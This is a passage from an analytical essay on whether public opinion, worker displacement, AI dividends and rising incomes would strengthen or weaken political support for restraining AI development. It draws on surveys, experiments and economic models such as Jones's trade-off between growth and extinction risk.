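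Culpepper and Thelen offer these cases as illustrations and say that the subject is too new for a systematic test. They also doubt that public anger lasts, and expect courts and competition authorities to restrain the companies for longer than consumers can. In 2016, for example, India's telecommunications regulator ruled against Facebook despite the company's $45 million publicity campaign for a free but limited internet service. Facebook had urged its users to write to the regulator, which objected that the company was turning a consultation into an "orchestrated opinion poll".

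### Whether AI companies have this power

Users increasingly depend on AI companies, but the public likes these companies less than it liked Google and Amazon in 2018. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that many Americans regularly used AI, including for questions about health and household budgets. But respondents disliked AI companies and their leaders, thought they had too much influence over politicians, and wanted lawmakers to rein in AI.

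In this respect AI companies resemble an electricity supplier, one of Culpepper and Thelen's own comparisons, more than they resemble Uber. People cannot do without electricity, but few love the company that sells it, so they want the state to keep it in check. Consumers may therefore support a politician who wants to regulate the company, though they would turn against one who cut off the power.

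If the comparison holds, AI companies' platform power protects them mainly against laws that would shut down services people already use. Culpepper and Thelen accept that consumers have no reason in principle to oppose rules that leave a service running. Most safety regulation would leave AI services running. A company fighting a halt to the training of more capable systems could warn users through its chatbot that the assistant would stop improving or that subscriptions would cost more, but this would be a weaker threat than Uber's threat to leave California.

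If a law forced one AI company to withdraw its chatbot, many of its users could switch to a rival's within minutes, so they would have little reason to protest. They would have more reason to protest a law that applied to every company, because they would have no chatbot to switch to. Platform power may therefore protect AI companies better against industry-wide limits, which supporters of restraint usually want, than against limits on a single company.

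The companies' influence should also vary from place to place. Airbnb had less political success than Uber in many cities because most of its guests lived and voted elsewhere. In New York, hotel unions, the hotel industry and affordable-housing campaigners formed a coalition against it, and its scattered customers were little help in lobbying local politicians. Similarly, people all over the country use the chatbots that run in a data centre, but the county officials who decide whether to allow it answer to the people who live nearby. Every member of Congress has constituents who use AI, so the companies should find it easier to exploit users' dependence in Congress than in a dispute over a local site.

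Fear of catastrophe could weaken even this advantage, because people feel that fear as citizens and parents, whatever they think of their own chatbot. A campaign against AI would have to remind people of that fear as effectively as the Danish unions reminded them of the welfare state.

### An experiment with shares in Israel

People can also gain from an industry by owning part of it. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, tested whether a small financial stake would change how Israelis voted. Before the March 2015 election, they recruited 1,345 Jewish Israelis from an internet survey panel and randomly assigned 1,036 to receive financial assets and 309 to a control group. Most of the first group received assets that tracked Israeli or Palestinian shares, and the rest received vouchers to invest. The stakes were worth about $50 or $100.

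Participants could trade for up to seven weeks. Each week they could buy or sell up to a tenth of their holdings, and anyone who made no decision lost that tenth. Jha and Shayo gave them no political messages and asked about politics in separate surveys, so that participants would not connect the two. When the researchers asked people what the study could teach, only one person mentioned the election.

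Peace with the Palestinians was the main issue dividing left and right in Israel. The left wanted to restart negotiations, and the right was sceptical of them.

| Vote in 2015 | Control group | Group assigned assets |
|---|---|---|
| All left-wing parties | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| Zionist Union (main left-wing party) | 21.5% | 25.2% |
| All right-wing parties | 35.8% | 31.2% |
| Likud (main right-wing party) | 20.2% | 15.2% |

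After Jha and Shayo adjusted for earlier votes and other characteristics, the left's gain was 5.9 percentage points and the right's loss was 4.4. The right's loss is less certain because it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The sample had about twice the electorate's proportion of centrist voters, who change parties more readily. Weighting the sample to match the electorate reduced the left's gain to 4.3 points but increased the right's loss to 5.1.

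Peace talks tend to raise share prices in both places, so the participants might have voted to increase the value of their own assets. To check this, Jha and Shayo had about a third of the asset group sell everything before the election. The effect on their votes was at least as strong. The participants seem instead to have learned about the economy. They paid somewhat more attention to economic issues and became more optimistic about what a peace agreement would do for Israel's economy. These two changes account for about 30 per cent of the effect on support for peace initiatives. The shift in voting intentions lasted at least a year, and $50 had almost as much effect as $100.

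A similar scheme with AI shares might make people more aware of what a halt to AI development would cost the economy, and lead some of them to defend it. But the Israeli participants became more worried about the economic risks of continued conflict, and people who followed AI shares every week might likewise become more worried about a crash or a serious accident, which could turn some of them against AI. Most American shareholders get no such weekly prompt. Many own AI companies through retirement funds that they rarely check, and this ownership has not made AI popular.

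### Dividends from AI profits

A public fund could give everyone a stake in AI, including people who own no shares. The government could finance it by taxing AI companies' profits or taking shares in them, then pay each citizen a yearly dividend. People could trace this payment to AI more easily than a small rise in wages, especially if the government called it an AI dividend.

Alaska has done something similar with oil. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend from the fund's investment earnings, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Alaskans have defended these payments. In 1999, 83 per cent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker roughly halved the dividend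 to help with a budget deficit. Walker later dropped his re-election campaign, and the next governor, Mike Dunleavy, won after promising to restore the full amount. Despite the dividend's popularity, legislators continued to pay less than the old formula provided for.

These disputes, however, were about the dividend, not oil. Alaskans' record on the oil industry is more mixed. The legislature raised oil taxes in 2007, but voters rejected another increase on the largest fields in 2020. The fund invests around the world, so residents could keep receiving a dividend for years if drilling slowed.

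An AI fund's effect on public support for restraint would depend on what it owned. If it held only AI companies' shares, a law that reduced their profits would also reduce everyone's dividend, giving the public a reason to oppose it. If the government invested the money across the whole economy, people could support restraint with less fear of losing their payment. AI companies that want the public to defend them would therefore prefer a fund tied to their own shares, while supporters of restraint would do better to insist on a broad one.

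A national dividend of $1,000 a year for each of 340 million Americans would also cost $340 billion a year. To fund this, a fund that paid out 4 per cent of its value each year would have to hold $8.5 trillion. The Israeli experiment suggests that a much smaller stake can change votes, but its participants had to follow their assets every week or lose money, whereas people who received an AI dividend would only have to cash it.

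## Whether workers who lose out turn against AI

People who lose their jobs to AI have much more at stake than most of the winners who might defend it. If these workers blamed AI, they could form the core of a movement for restraint. The argument's fourth premise is that they won't form one, because they are few, receive compensation or blame something else. Most research on this premise concerns factory robots, office computers and foreign trade, and shows how people reacted to losses before current AI existed. Newer surveys cover AI directly, and some suggest that workers who feel threatened by it want to slow it down.

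### Blaming foreigners for automation

Between 1987 and 2018 American manufacturers almost doubled their output while cutting their workforce by about 30 per cent, largely because of better machines. Yet few people named automation as a concern when the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, asked in 2016 what the country's most important problem was. Only three of 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

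Many of the workers whose jobs were most at risk from automation seem to have blamed foreigners. The survey also asked people to describe their jobs, so the views of 2,652 workers can be compared with an estimate of how easily computers could take over each occupation. Workers whose occupations were easier to automate were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want tighter limits on immigration. Differences in education, income, party and exposure to imports did not explain this pattern. It also held among workers such as teachers and waiters, who face almost no competition from imports, so it was probably not just a response to real losses from trade. But a survey taken at one time cannot prove that fear of machines caused these views.

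Foreign competition is an easier target than automation. When a factory moves to Mexico, everyone in town sees it close, while machines usually replace workers gradually and out of public view. Politicians can promise a tariff or a border wall, but have no equally simple remedy for automation. People also like technology. In a 2011 survey, only 7 per cent of Americans thought more emphasis on developing it would be a bad thing.

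Even so, people may come to judge AI much as they judge globalisation. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues use an experiment with 6,000 people to argue that attitudes to the two have common foundations.

Workers may also find AI easier to blame than earlier machines. Few people could name the maker of a factory robot, but the heads of AI companies are famous and very rich, and they often predict in public that their products will destroy jobs. Free Systems cites the writer Jasmine Sun, who sees general hostility towards elites turning into anger at AI billionaires.

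### Warnings that leave policy preferences unchanged

Even people who know that machines threaten their jobs may not want anything new from government. The Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019) summarises three experiments on this by the political scientist Baobao Zhang. Making people more aware of workplace automation did not reduce their opposition to globalisation or increase their support for policies to prepare workers for disruption. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), participants kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater threat to jobs.

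Zhang and Anil Menon later ran a similar experiment about AI, described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group received no date. Participants then said how much they worried about losing their jobs and whether they supported policies such as retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation.

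The forecasts made people slightly more worried but hardly changed the policies they supported. Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable than a warning of imminent disruption.

These experiments suggest that campaigners will struggle to win support for restraint merely by predicting job losses. They are weaker evidence of how people would react to the losses themselves. A reader can dismiss a paragraph about AI replacing nurses more easily than a nurse can dismiss her hospital cutting half her ward's staff. In March 2024, few participants could have seen AI do most of their own work.

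### Compensation and votes

Workers who lose their jobs may vote against the government without campaigning against the cause of their job loss. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) compared layoffs caused by foreign competition with changes in the president's share of the vote. The layoff data came from 22,287 applications made between 1996 and 2004 to a federal programme for workers harmed by trade. The applications covered about 2.1 million workers in roughly half of American counties.

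According to the press release *Punishing Presidents at the polls could be on the increase* (2011), President George W. Bush lost between 0.2 and 4 percentage points of support in counties where jobs had gone overseas. This came to about 180,000 votes in the 2004 election, or one for every 7.1 jobs lost to foreign competition. Margalit estimated that the true figure was closer to one vote for every 3.5 jobs, because about half the electorate had already opposed Bush in 2000 and he could not lose their votes.

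Bush lost less support where the government had approved the workers' applications for help. Successful applicants could get two years of wage insurance, help with retraining costs and tax credits for health care. The help in Margalit's study was not assigned at random, so the places that received it may have differed in other ways. The result is also about anger at a president, and people can forgive a president and still want tariffs.

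Surveys that followed the same Americans through the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020 suggest that people more exposed to trade-related layoffs became more protectionist but hardly changed how they voted. Workers displaced by AI might likewise want limits on it without voting for candidates who offer them.

Older evidence suggests that compensation can reduce opposition to technology itself. The US Office of Technology Assessment reported in 1983 that unions usually accepted new technology willingly, and that those that objected tended to stop once their leaders were convinced that members would not suffer or would be adequately compensated.

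Anthropic has suggested a scheme called Automation Adjustment Assistance, modelled on the trade programme, for workers displaced by AI. If workers had to show that AI had cost them their jobs, every successful application would be an official finding that AI was to blame. Margalit found that voters reacted much more strongly to job losses from foreign competition than to other job losses, and suggested that this was because a foreign country gave them a recognisable "villain". The scheme might therefore ease the losses of workers who received help, but have the unwanted effect of making their neighbours more likely to blame AI.

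### Workers who gain from new technology

Probably only a minority of workers lost out from earlier office technology. *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, by Gallego, Kurer and Schöll, tracks how British workers' situation and political views changed from 1997 to 2017 as their industries invested more in computers and software. Because it follows the same people over time, it can separate the effect of this investment from lasting differences between groups such as bankers and builders.

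Workers with middle or high levels of education generally earned more as their industries digitalised, and unemployment did not rise substantially. Gallego and colleagues call these workers "ordinary winners" to distinguish them from technology billionaires. They became more likely to vote, to support the Conservative Party and to support whichever party was in government. There was some evidence that low-skilled workers moved towards right-wing populists, so digitalisation may have widened political divisions.

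The winners did not need to credit computers for their gains. British parties said little about digitalisation in their manifestos, and Gallego and colleagues suggest that voters may have felt more satisfied and rewarded the government. This fits the weak version of the argument about AI but is not evidence for the strong version, because no party was asking these workers to defend computers against a proposed limit.

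Many workers now seem to expect similar gains from AI. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Western European workers whose jobs are highly exposed to AI tend to expect better pay and prospects, and argues that this will weaken their support for redistribution. *What is Work For?* (2026), which covers four countries, finds that workers who report more exposure to AI in their own jobs view its wider effects more favourably. But exposed workers may change their minds if their pay does not rise.

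### What workers who feel threatened want

Workers who feel threatened by technology often want government to slow it down. *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, which predates the spread of chatbots, found that most people viewed new workplace technology positively and few wanted to delay it. Those who worried about it did support slowing innovation, but they were hardly more likely than others to ask for compensation.

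Borwein, Magistro and Alvarez found a similar preference in a survey about AI. They asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would win and lose from it, then grouped people who gave similar answers. A significant part of the public thought that AI would harm consumers and replace workers' skills instead of complementing them. These people preferred policies that delay job losses over policies that help workers adapt.

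These beliefs already divide voters along party lines, and Borwein and colleagues think politicians could easily exploit them. Their audience could also include writers, managers and other office workers. AI may make these workers feel an economic insecurity that they did not feel during previous technological changes, according to PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*.

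An experiment by Haddad, who studies the politics of automation, suggests that warnings can sometimes change what these workers want. Haddad showed 1,002 American white-collar workers videos presenting AI as either a threat to jobs or a tool that makes people more productive. The threat had much more effect than the optimistic message. Among participants with less education, it increased support for regulating AI over redistributing wealth, apparently because they worried about AI's effects on society as a whole. The threat also turned Republicans against social safety nets, while Democrats' views did not change significantly.

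Haddad's results differ from Menon and Zhang's, perhaps because video is more vivid than text or because all of Haddad's participants did white-collar work. Neither experiment measured whether the change in views lasted long enough to affect a vote.

Money may be a poor substitute for some of the jobs that AI threatens. In *What is Work For?*, people who valued their work for its meaning, community or status reacted most strongly when they thought technology would damage employment in their field. This difference was at least as large among well-paid and white-collar workers as among manual and service workers. A bookkeeper who worked only for the money might be satisfied with a payment equal to her old salary, but a literary translator who was proud of her craft might not be.

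However, a law can slow job losses without directly slowing AI development. A law that made publishers employ human translators for another five years would restrain the use of AI in publishing, but AI companies could go on training more capable systems. The law would slow development only indirectly, by reducing the companies' sales.

### Uncertainty about who will lose

People who will eventually gain from AI could still oppose it. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 that voters may reject a change that would benefit most of them, if they do not know in advance who will benefit.

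Suppose AI would make 51 people in a community of 100 better off by 5 each and the other 49 worse off by 1 each. If everyone knew their own result, they would vote to allow AI by 51 to 49. Now suppose only 49 of the winners know who they are. The other 51 know that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, but not which. Together they will gain 10 and lose 49, so each expects to lose 39/51, or about 0.76. All 51 therefore vote to stop AI, although it would make the community better off by 206.

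| What people know before the vote | Votes to allow AI | Votes to stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knows their own result | 51 | 49 |
| Only 49 of the winners know | 49 | 51 |
| Nobody knows | 100 | 0 |

Uncertainty does not always increase opposition. If nobody knew their own result, each person would expect an average gain of 2.06 and vote to allow AI. Opposition grows when some winners learn that they are safe, because this leaves worse odds for everyone else. For example, if electricians and surgeons became confident that AI would raise their incomes, accountants might conclude that most of the losses would fall on people like them.

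The timing of the vote also matters. Once AI had spread and everyone knew whether they had gained or lost, the same community would vote 51 to 49 to keep it. Supporters of restraint would therefore have their best chance while people were still unsure. In reality, though, AI can spread without a vote, so by the time a proposal to limit it reached the ballot, many of the people who hadn't known they would gain might have found out that they had.

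Researchers cannot yet tell most workers whether they will gain or lose from AI. According to *AI’s Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), models differ widely in their forecasts of which occupations are most vulnerable to AI, which may explain why public opinion remains unsettled.

People also tend to be optimistic about themselves. In 2016, two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of the work people then did within 50 years, but four-fifths thought their own jobs would still exist. In the example, anyone who thought she had more than a one in six chance of gaining would vote to allow AI. The true chance for the 51 uncertain people is about one in 25, so modest overconfidence would not change the result, but the kind found in 2016 might.

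### Hall's prediction of a backlash

Andy Hall argues in Free Systems that Americans are anxious about AI but that there is not yet a backlash, meaning public hostility that has turned into demands for specific, punitive policies. He predicts that a backlash will begin if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame.

Hall admits that the two-point threshold is arbitrary, but he bases it on past elections. By recent estimates, the president's party loses about one point of vote share for each one-point rise in unemployment, so the Republicans could lose two points if unemployment rose by two points before the 2028 election. Donald Trump won the popular vote in 2024 by about 49.8 per cent to 48.3, and losing two points to the Democrats would have put him behind. A rise of five or six points, as in the recession after the 2008 financial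 crisis, would probably bring the Republicans a heavy defeat. Amodei has warned of unemployment between 10 and 20 per cent within five years, which is too far outside recent experience for Hall's arithmetic to apply.

*From Pink Slips to Polling Stations* (Hernandez Martinez, Krolikowski and McCallum, 2026), a study of past layoffs, casts some doubt on this arithmetic. The researchers collected about 85,000 notices that American employers filed before closing plants or laying off many workers. They used elections from 1996 to 2024 to compare counties that had large layoffs with similar counties in the same state that did not. The typical large layoff affected 206 workers, or about 1.1 per cent of the county's labour force.

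After a large layoff, Republican votes as a share of the county's voting-age citizens fell by 0.32 percentage points, and Democratic votes rose by 0.18 points. Only about half of these citizens vote, so the Republican share of votes cast fell by roughly half a point. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues say a one-point rise in the county's unemployment rate has a comparable effect, so the effect they find is about half as large as the one Hall assumes. However, their method cannot detect a change in the national mood that affects every county, which a nationwide wave of layoffs might cause.

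The layoffs helped Democrats without clearly hurting whichever party was in power. Survey evidence suggests that this happened because turnout changed, not because voters switched parties. This pattern implies the same prediction for 2028 as Hall's, because the president is a Republican. But if it held under a Democratic president, the president's party would have less reason to fear punishment for job losses.

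Hall's threshold also measures when unemployment could change who wins an election, not when voters will demand limits on AI. A new president might respond with tax cuts or public works. Hall does expect displaced workers to demand bans on using AI in particular industries, a right for workers to refuse automation, and much heavier taxes than AI companies have proposed. The bans would restrain AI, but governments could spend the tax revenue on compensating workers and let AI keep spreading.

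Hall expects job losses to cause more anger in a boom than in a recession. In a recession, the unemployed can hope that growth will bring their jobs back, but in an AI boom the economy would already be growing without them. The closest precedents are the Industrial Revolution, which politics took most of a century to adjust to, and the smaller "China shock", in which Chinese imports destroyed American factory jobs.

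But a boom would also benefit many ordinary people, who might reward the government as British workers did. Hall's estimate is based mostly on elections held when jobs and output rose or fell together, so it cannot show whether the winners' satisfaction would outweigh the losers' anger.

### Jobs and fears in 2026

Neither of Hall's conditions seems to have been met so far. In May 2026 Hall saw hardly any evidence in employment figures that people were losing their jobs to AI. Recent graduates, who used to have a lower unemployment rate than workers in general, now had a slightly higher one. But this reversal began in late 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT, and probably reflects a surge in the number of graduates. Americans also worked slightly more hours in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, which would be surprising if unemployment had risen by two points.

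Economists do not generally expect such a rise soon. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) compares predictions from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The typical member of each group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030, but the economy to grow by only 2.5 per cent a year. If AI surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks, experts expected growth of about 4 per cent.

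Hall reports that economists expected unemployment of around 5 per cent, or 6 per cent if AI progressed rapidly. That one-point difference is only half of Hall's threshold. But official unemployment counts only people who are looking for work. With rapid progress, the economists' forecasts for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 ranged from about 45 to 65 per cent. If displaced workers gave up looking, AI could leave millions of people without jobs without unemployment reaching Hall's threshold.

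Workers' fears have risen faster than job losses. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27 per cent of workers told the polling company Gallup they worried technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. The figure was 13 per cent in 2017, according to Sputnik's Chinese-language report on the same poll, *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026). The fear was more common among workers aged 18 to 44 (34 per cent) than among older workers (19 per cent). Among all workers, 24 per cent worried about being laid off.

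Almost three-quarters of workers still did not fear obsolescence, and Gallup's question was about technology in general. But the rise suggests that the public could be ready to blame AI before it has destroyed many jobs. If a financial crash raised unemployment by two percentage points, people who already feared AI might blame it, much as workers threatened by automation seem to have blamed immigrants. Hall's conditions would then be met even though AI had not caused the losses, and support for limiting AI might fade once employers started hiring again.

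## Whether richer people want more safety

People who gain from AI will oppose limits on it only if they value further gains more than the safety they give up. Economists have a reason to doubt that they will. An extra $1,000 a year means a great deal to someone who struggles to pay the rent and little to someone who already lives well, but the richer person has at least as much to lose by dying. If AI made people much richer, they might become less willing to risk their lives for more money, and so might want more restraint.

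Charles Jones developed this idea in *Life and Growth* (2016). Under standard assumptions about what people want, the value they place on life can rise faster than their consumption. A society may then do best to grow much more slowly than it could. Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

### When to stop

In the simplest version of Jones's model, AI raises everyone's consumption at a rate g for as long as society uses it, and each year of use carries a probability d of killing everyone. A single decision-maker chooses the number of years, T. If humanity survives, consumption then stays at the level it has reached. The decision-maker wants to maximise

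e^(−dT) × u(c)

The first term is the chance of surviving T years, and u(c) is a person's well-being from a year of consumption c, with death counted as zero.

One more year of AI adds gc to consumption. Each extra dollar is worth u′(c) in well-being, so the gain is g × c × u′(c). The cost is a probability d of losing u(c). Continuing is worthwhile while the gain exceeds the cost, which rearranges to

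v < g/d, where v = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of an American's life at around $250,000 and puts average yearly consumption at around $40,000, so v is about 6 today. If AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, g/d is 10, and society should continue until v rises from 6 to 10.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists express this as a number called relative risk aversion. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of her next dollar when the number is 1 (log utility), and cuts it to a quarter when the number is 2.

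If today's consumption is set at 1, v equals 6 + ln(c) under log utility. It reaches 10 when people consume about 55 times as much as today. At 10 per cent growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that period is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. With relative risk aversion of 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent. Society should then stop after about 4.5 years, when the cumulative risk of extinction is 4 per cent.

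| Relative risk aversion | Years of AI before stopping | Consumption by then (today = 1) | Chance of extinction | Highest yearly risk worth taking once consumption has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0.4% |

The last column follows from the same rule. Today, 10 per cent growth would justify a yearly risk of up to 10/6, or about 1.7 per cent, in all three cases. If consumption doubled, someone with relative risk aversion of 2 would accept less than half that risk for the same growth.

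Jones made up the 1 per cent risk for illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it. At 2 per cent, g/d is 5, which is below 6, so society should stop at once even with log utility. Slower growth also justifies less risk. If AI added only 0.9 per cent a year to consumption, as in Jones's calculation for automating all cognitive work, a yearly risk above 0.15 per cent would be too high.

People who agree about the danger of AI could still disagree about whether to accept it. With relative risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average has a v of 2.5 and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent for 10 per cent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than 0.8 per cent for the same growth. On this reasoning, a boom would erode support for AI most if it mainly enriched poorer people, because they start out the most willing to accept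 the risk.

But the change would be slow. At America's usual growth of 2 per cent a year, consumption would take about 23 years to rise by 57 per cent. The 0.7 per cent rise in real hourly pay over the past year would hardly change anyone's attitude to risk.

### Longer lives

Richer people may also want AI to cure their diseases. In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and adopting it carries some probability of killing everyone immediately. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and people live for 100 years on average. With relative risk aversion of 2, annual growth of 10 per cent from AI would justify an extinction risk of up to 4.9 per cent. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average, the maximum acceptable risk would rise to 29 per cent.

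Nearly all of this increase comes from the longer lives. By the same formula, halving the death rate without extra growth would justify a risk of about 26 per cent, while even infinite consumption alone would justify only 7.1 per cent. With relative risk aversion of 2, a year of life today is worth 6 units of well-being and can never be worth more than 7, however much a person consumes. The value of extra years of life has no such ceiling, and a person who weighs cancer against an AI disaster is comparing two risks of death.

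The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes this further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers only the interests of people alive today. He compares building AI far more capable than humans to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", meaning old age. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, in the simplest case success would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Someone with 40 years left would then gain on average even if the chance of extinction were 97 per cent, since a 3 per cent chance of living 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average.

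That calculation assumes that AI brings enormous medical advances, and it ignores people not yet born. It also compares launching AI now with never launching it. When Bostrom lets the launch date vary, he finds that waiting for safer AI is often worthwhile, though usually not for long. Jones also notes that delaying AI may be best while safety research can still reduce the risk.

Rising incomes could therefore either strengthen or weaken support for restraint. As voters grow richer, they have less reason to accept danger from AI if they expect it to bring mainly higher pay and better gadgets, but more reason if they expect it to cure heart disease, because they have more to gain from staying alive. AI companies would therefore do better to promise medical treatments than more money.

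### What people pay for safety

How fast demand for safety rises with income is an empirical question. Economists measure this demand with the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people would together pay to prevent one expected death. They estimate it mainly from the extra pay workers require to take dangerous jobs.

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) reports that reviews of such studies put the income elasticity of this value at between 0.7 and 1.5, so a 10 per cent rise in income raises it by roughly 7 to 15 per cent. In Jones's stopping model, a 10 per cent rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by about 12 per cent with log utility and about 23 per cent with relative risk aversion of 2. Only the log utility figure falls within the range from the reviews, so the evidence fits that version of the model, in which people go on gambling for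 decades, better than the version in which they soon stop.

The long-run trend is similar. Between 1940 and 2024, the value of a statistical life in the United States rose by 2.2 per cent a year after inflation, roughly as fast as consumption. If both keep growing at the same rate, v stays at 6 and people accept the same yearly risk for the same rate of growth, however rich they become. The trend is uncertain because the early figures come from census wage data and the latest from the Department of Transportation.

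Even then, people would become more cautious about a gain of a fixed size. In the earlier example of 100 people, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 was enough to cancel a winner's $1,000 gain. If her income and the value she put on her life both doubled, a risk of 1 in 20,000 would be enough. Growing richer should therefore make people more willing to limit AI if its benefits level off, but not if the benefits keep growing in proportion to their incomes.

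New inventions are one reason why extra income might keep its value. Trammell and Jones give the example of Nathan Rothschild, a very rich banker who died of an infection in 1836. More of the goods that existed then would have done little for him, but antibiotics might have saved his life. Trammell and Jones estimate that Americans' lifetime well-being has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional calculations suggest that it has about doubled. Their estimate depends heavily on the interest rate they assume. If they use a rate four percentage points above that on short-term government debt, well-being falls by more than half over the same period. Still, if AI produces new kinds of goods, and not just more of the old ones, people may tire of its benefits more slowly than Jones's stopping model implies.

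### Income and views on AI rules

Choices about dangerous jobs are weak evidence of what people want governments to do about AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) provide more direct evidence from a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Compared with people with low incomes, those with high incomes scored 0.62 points higher and those with middle incomes scored 0.39 points higher. These differences remained after Lundgren and Tallberg accounted for country, age, education, occupation and how risky people thought AI was.

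This fits the view that richer people want more safety, but people can agree that AI "requires regulation" without giving anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people to choose between pairs of proposals, some meant to protect people from harm by AI and others to promote innovation. On average, a proposal was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen if its aim was safety. This advantage was 8.5 points smaller among people with a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job than among people with none of the three.

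The people with the most money and education thus put *less* weight on safety when they had to trade it against innovation. They may expect to gain more from AI, as one would expect from the original argument, or they may know more people who work with it. The comparison cannot separate the effect of income from those of education and occupation, and Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned it before they collected the data. The result is consistent with Navigator Research's finding that Americans who felt financially confident were less anxious about AI.

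Differences between countries suggest the opposite. The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, the three high-income countries in the survey. It was weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India, the poorest of the seven countries. In China it was too small to distinguish from zero. Yet Chinese respondents agreed most strongly that AI requires regulation (5.59 out of 7) and Indians least strongly (4.77), while Brazilians and Germans gave almost identical answers.

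Seven countries are too few to separate the effect of income from the effects of political systems or the importance of the local AI industry. A single survey also compares rich people with poor ones, whereas the theory is about what happens when the same people become richer. None of the proposals was to halt AI, so respondents may have had safety regulation in mind.

### From one decision-maker to millions of voters

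Unlike the decision-maker in Jones's model, voters don't know the risk and can't stop AI everywhere, and their beliefs about the risk matter much more than their incomes. With relative risk aversion of 2, doubling someone's consumption roughly halves the risk she will accept. But two voters' estimates of the yearly risk may differ a hundredfold, for example 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. With 10 per cent annual growth, the voter with the higher estimate should want to stop after 4.5 years, and the other after about 50 years, when people would consume 143 times as much as today.

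Some economists use the link between wealth and safety to argue for faster growth. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) model a planner who can give up consumption to make dangerous technologies safer. While society is poor, the planner accepts the danger, and the yearly risk of catastrophe climbs. Once society is rich enough, the planner spends heavily on safety and the risk falls. They call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

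In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative simulation, which starts in 1949, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent today and begins to fall in about 2049. Civilisation has a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on, and jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because people would spend less time in the dangerous period. In a 2025 revision of the paper, they conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high. These results depend on somebody buying the safety that a richer society can afford. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that faster growth could increase the risk if policy failed badly enough.

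Current spending suggests that policy falls well short of what a social planner would choose. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the $10 million at which American agencies typically value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. After allowing for the chance that the money achieves little, Jones finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing AI's risks is justified in most of the cases considered, even if people care nothing for future generations. For the United States, that would be nearly $290 billion a year. In Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a social planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid even some small extinction risks.

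By contrast, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that people spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risks of every kind. They think this is probably far too low, since it leaves out the consumption that people forgo because of safety rules. But the true figure would have to be thousands of times higher to match Jones's. Most such spending would also go toward making AI safer rather than slowing it down.

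People have given up a great deal for safety before. Jones points out that Americans lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, mostly by limiting their own activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. But staying at home in 2020 made a person safer at once, whatever her neighbours did, whereas giving up a chatbot leaves her in as much danger from AI as before. If she campaigns for a limit on AI instead, she faces the free-rider problem that Olson described. During the pandemic, people also saw the danger every day, in the death count on the news and the illness of people they knew. Voters who have never seen AI kill anyone may not consider whether they need protection from it, even if they have become rich enough to want more.

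## Public concern about AI and its small effect on votes

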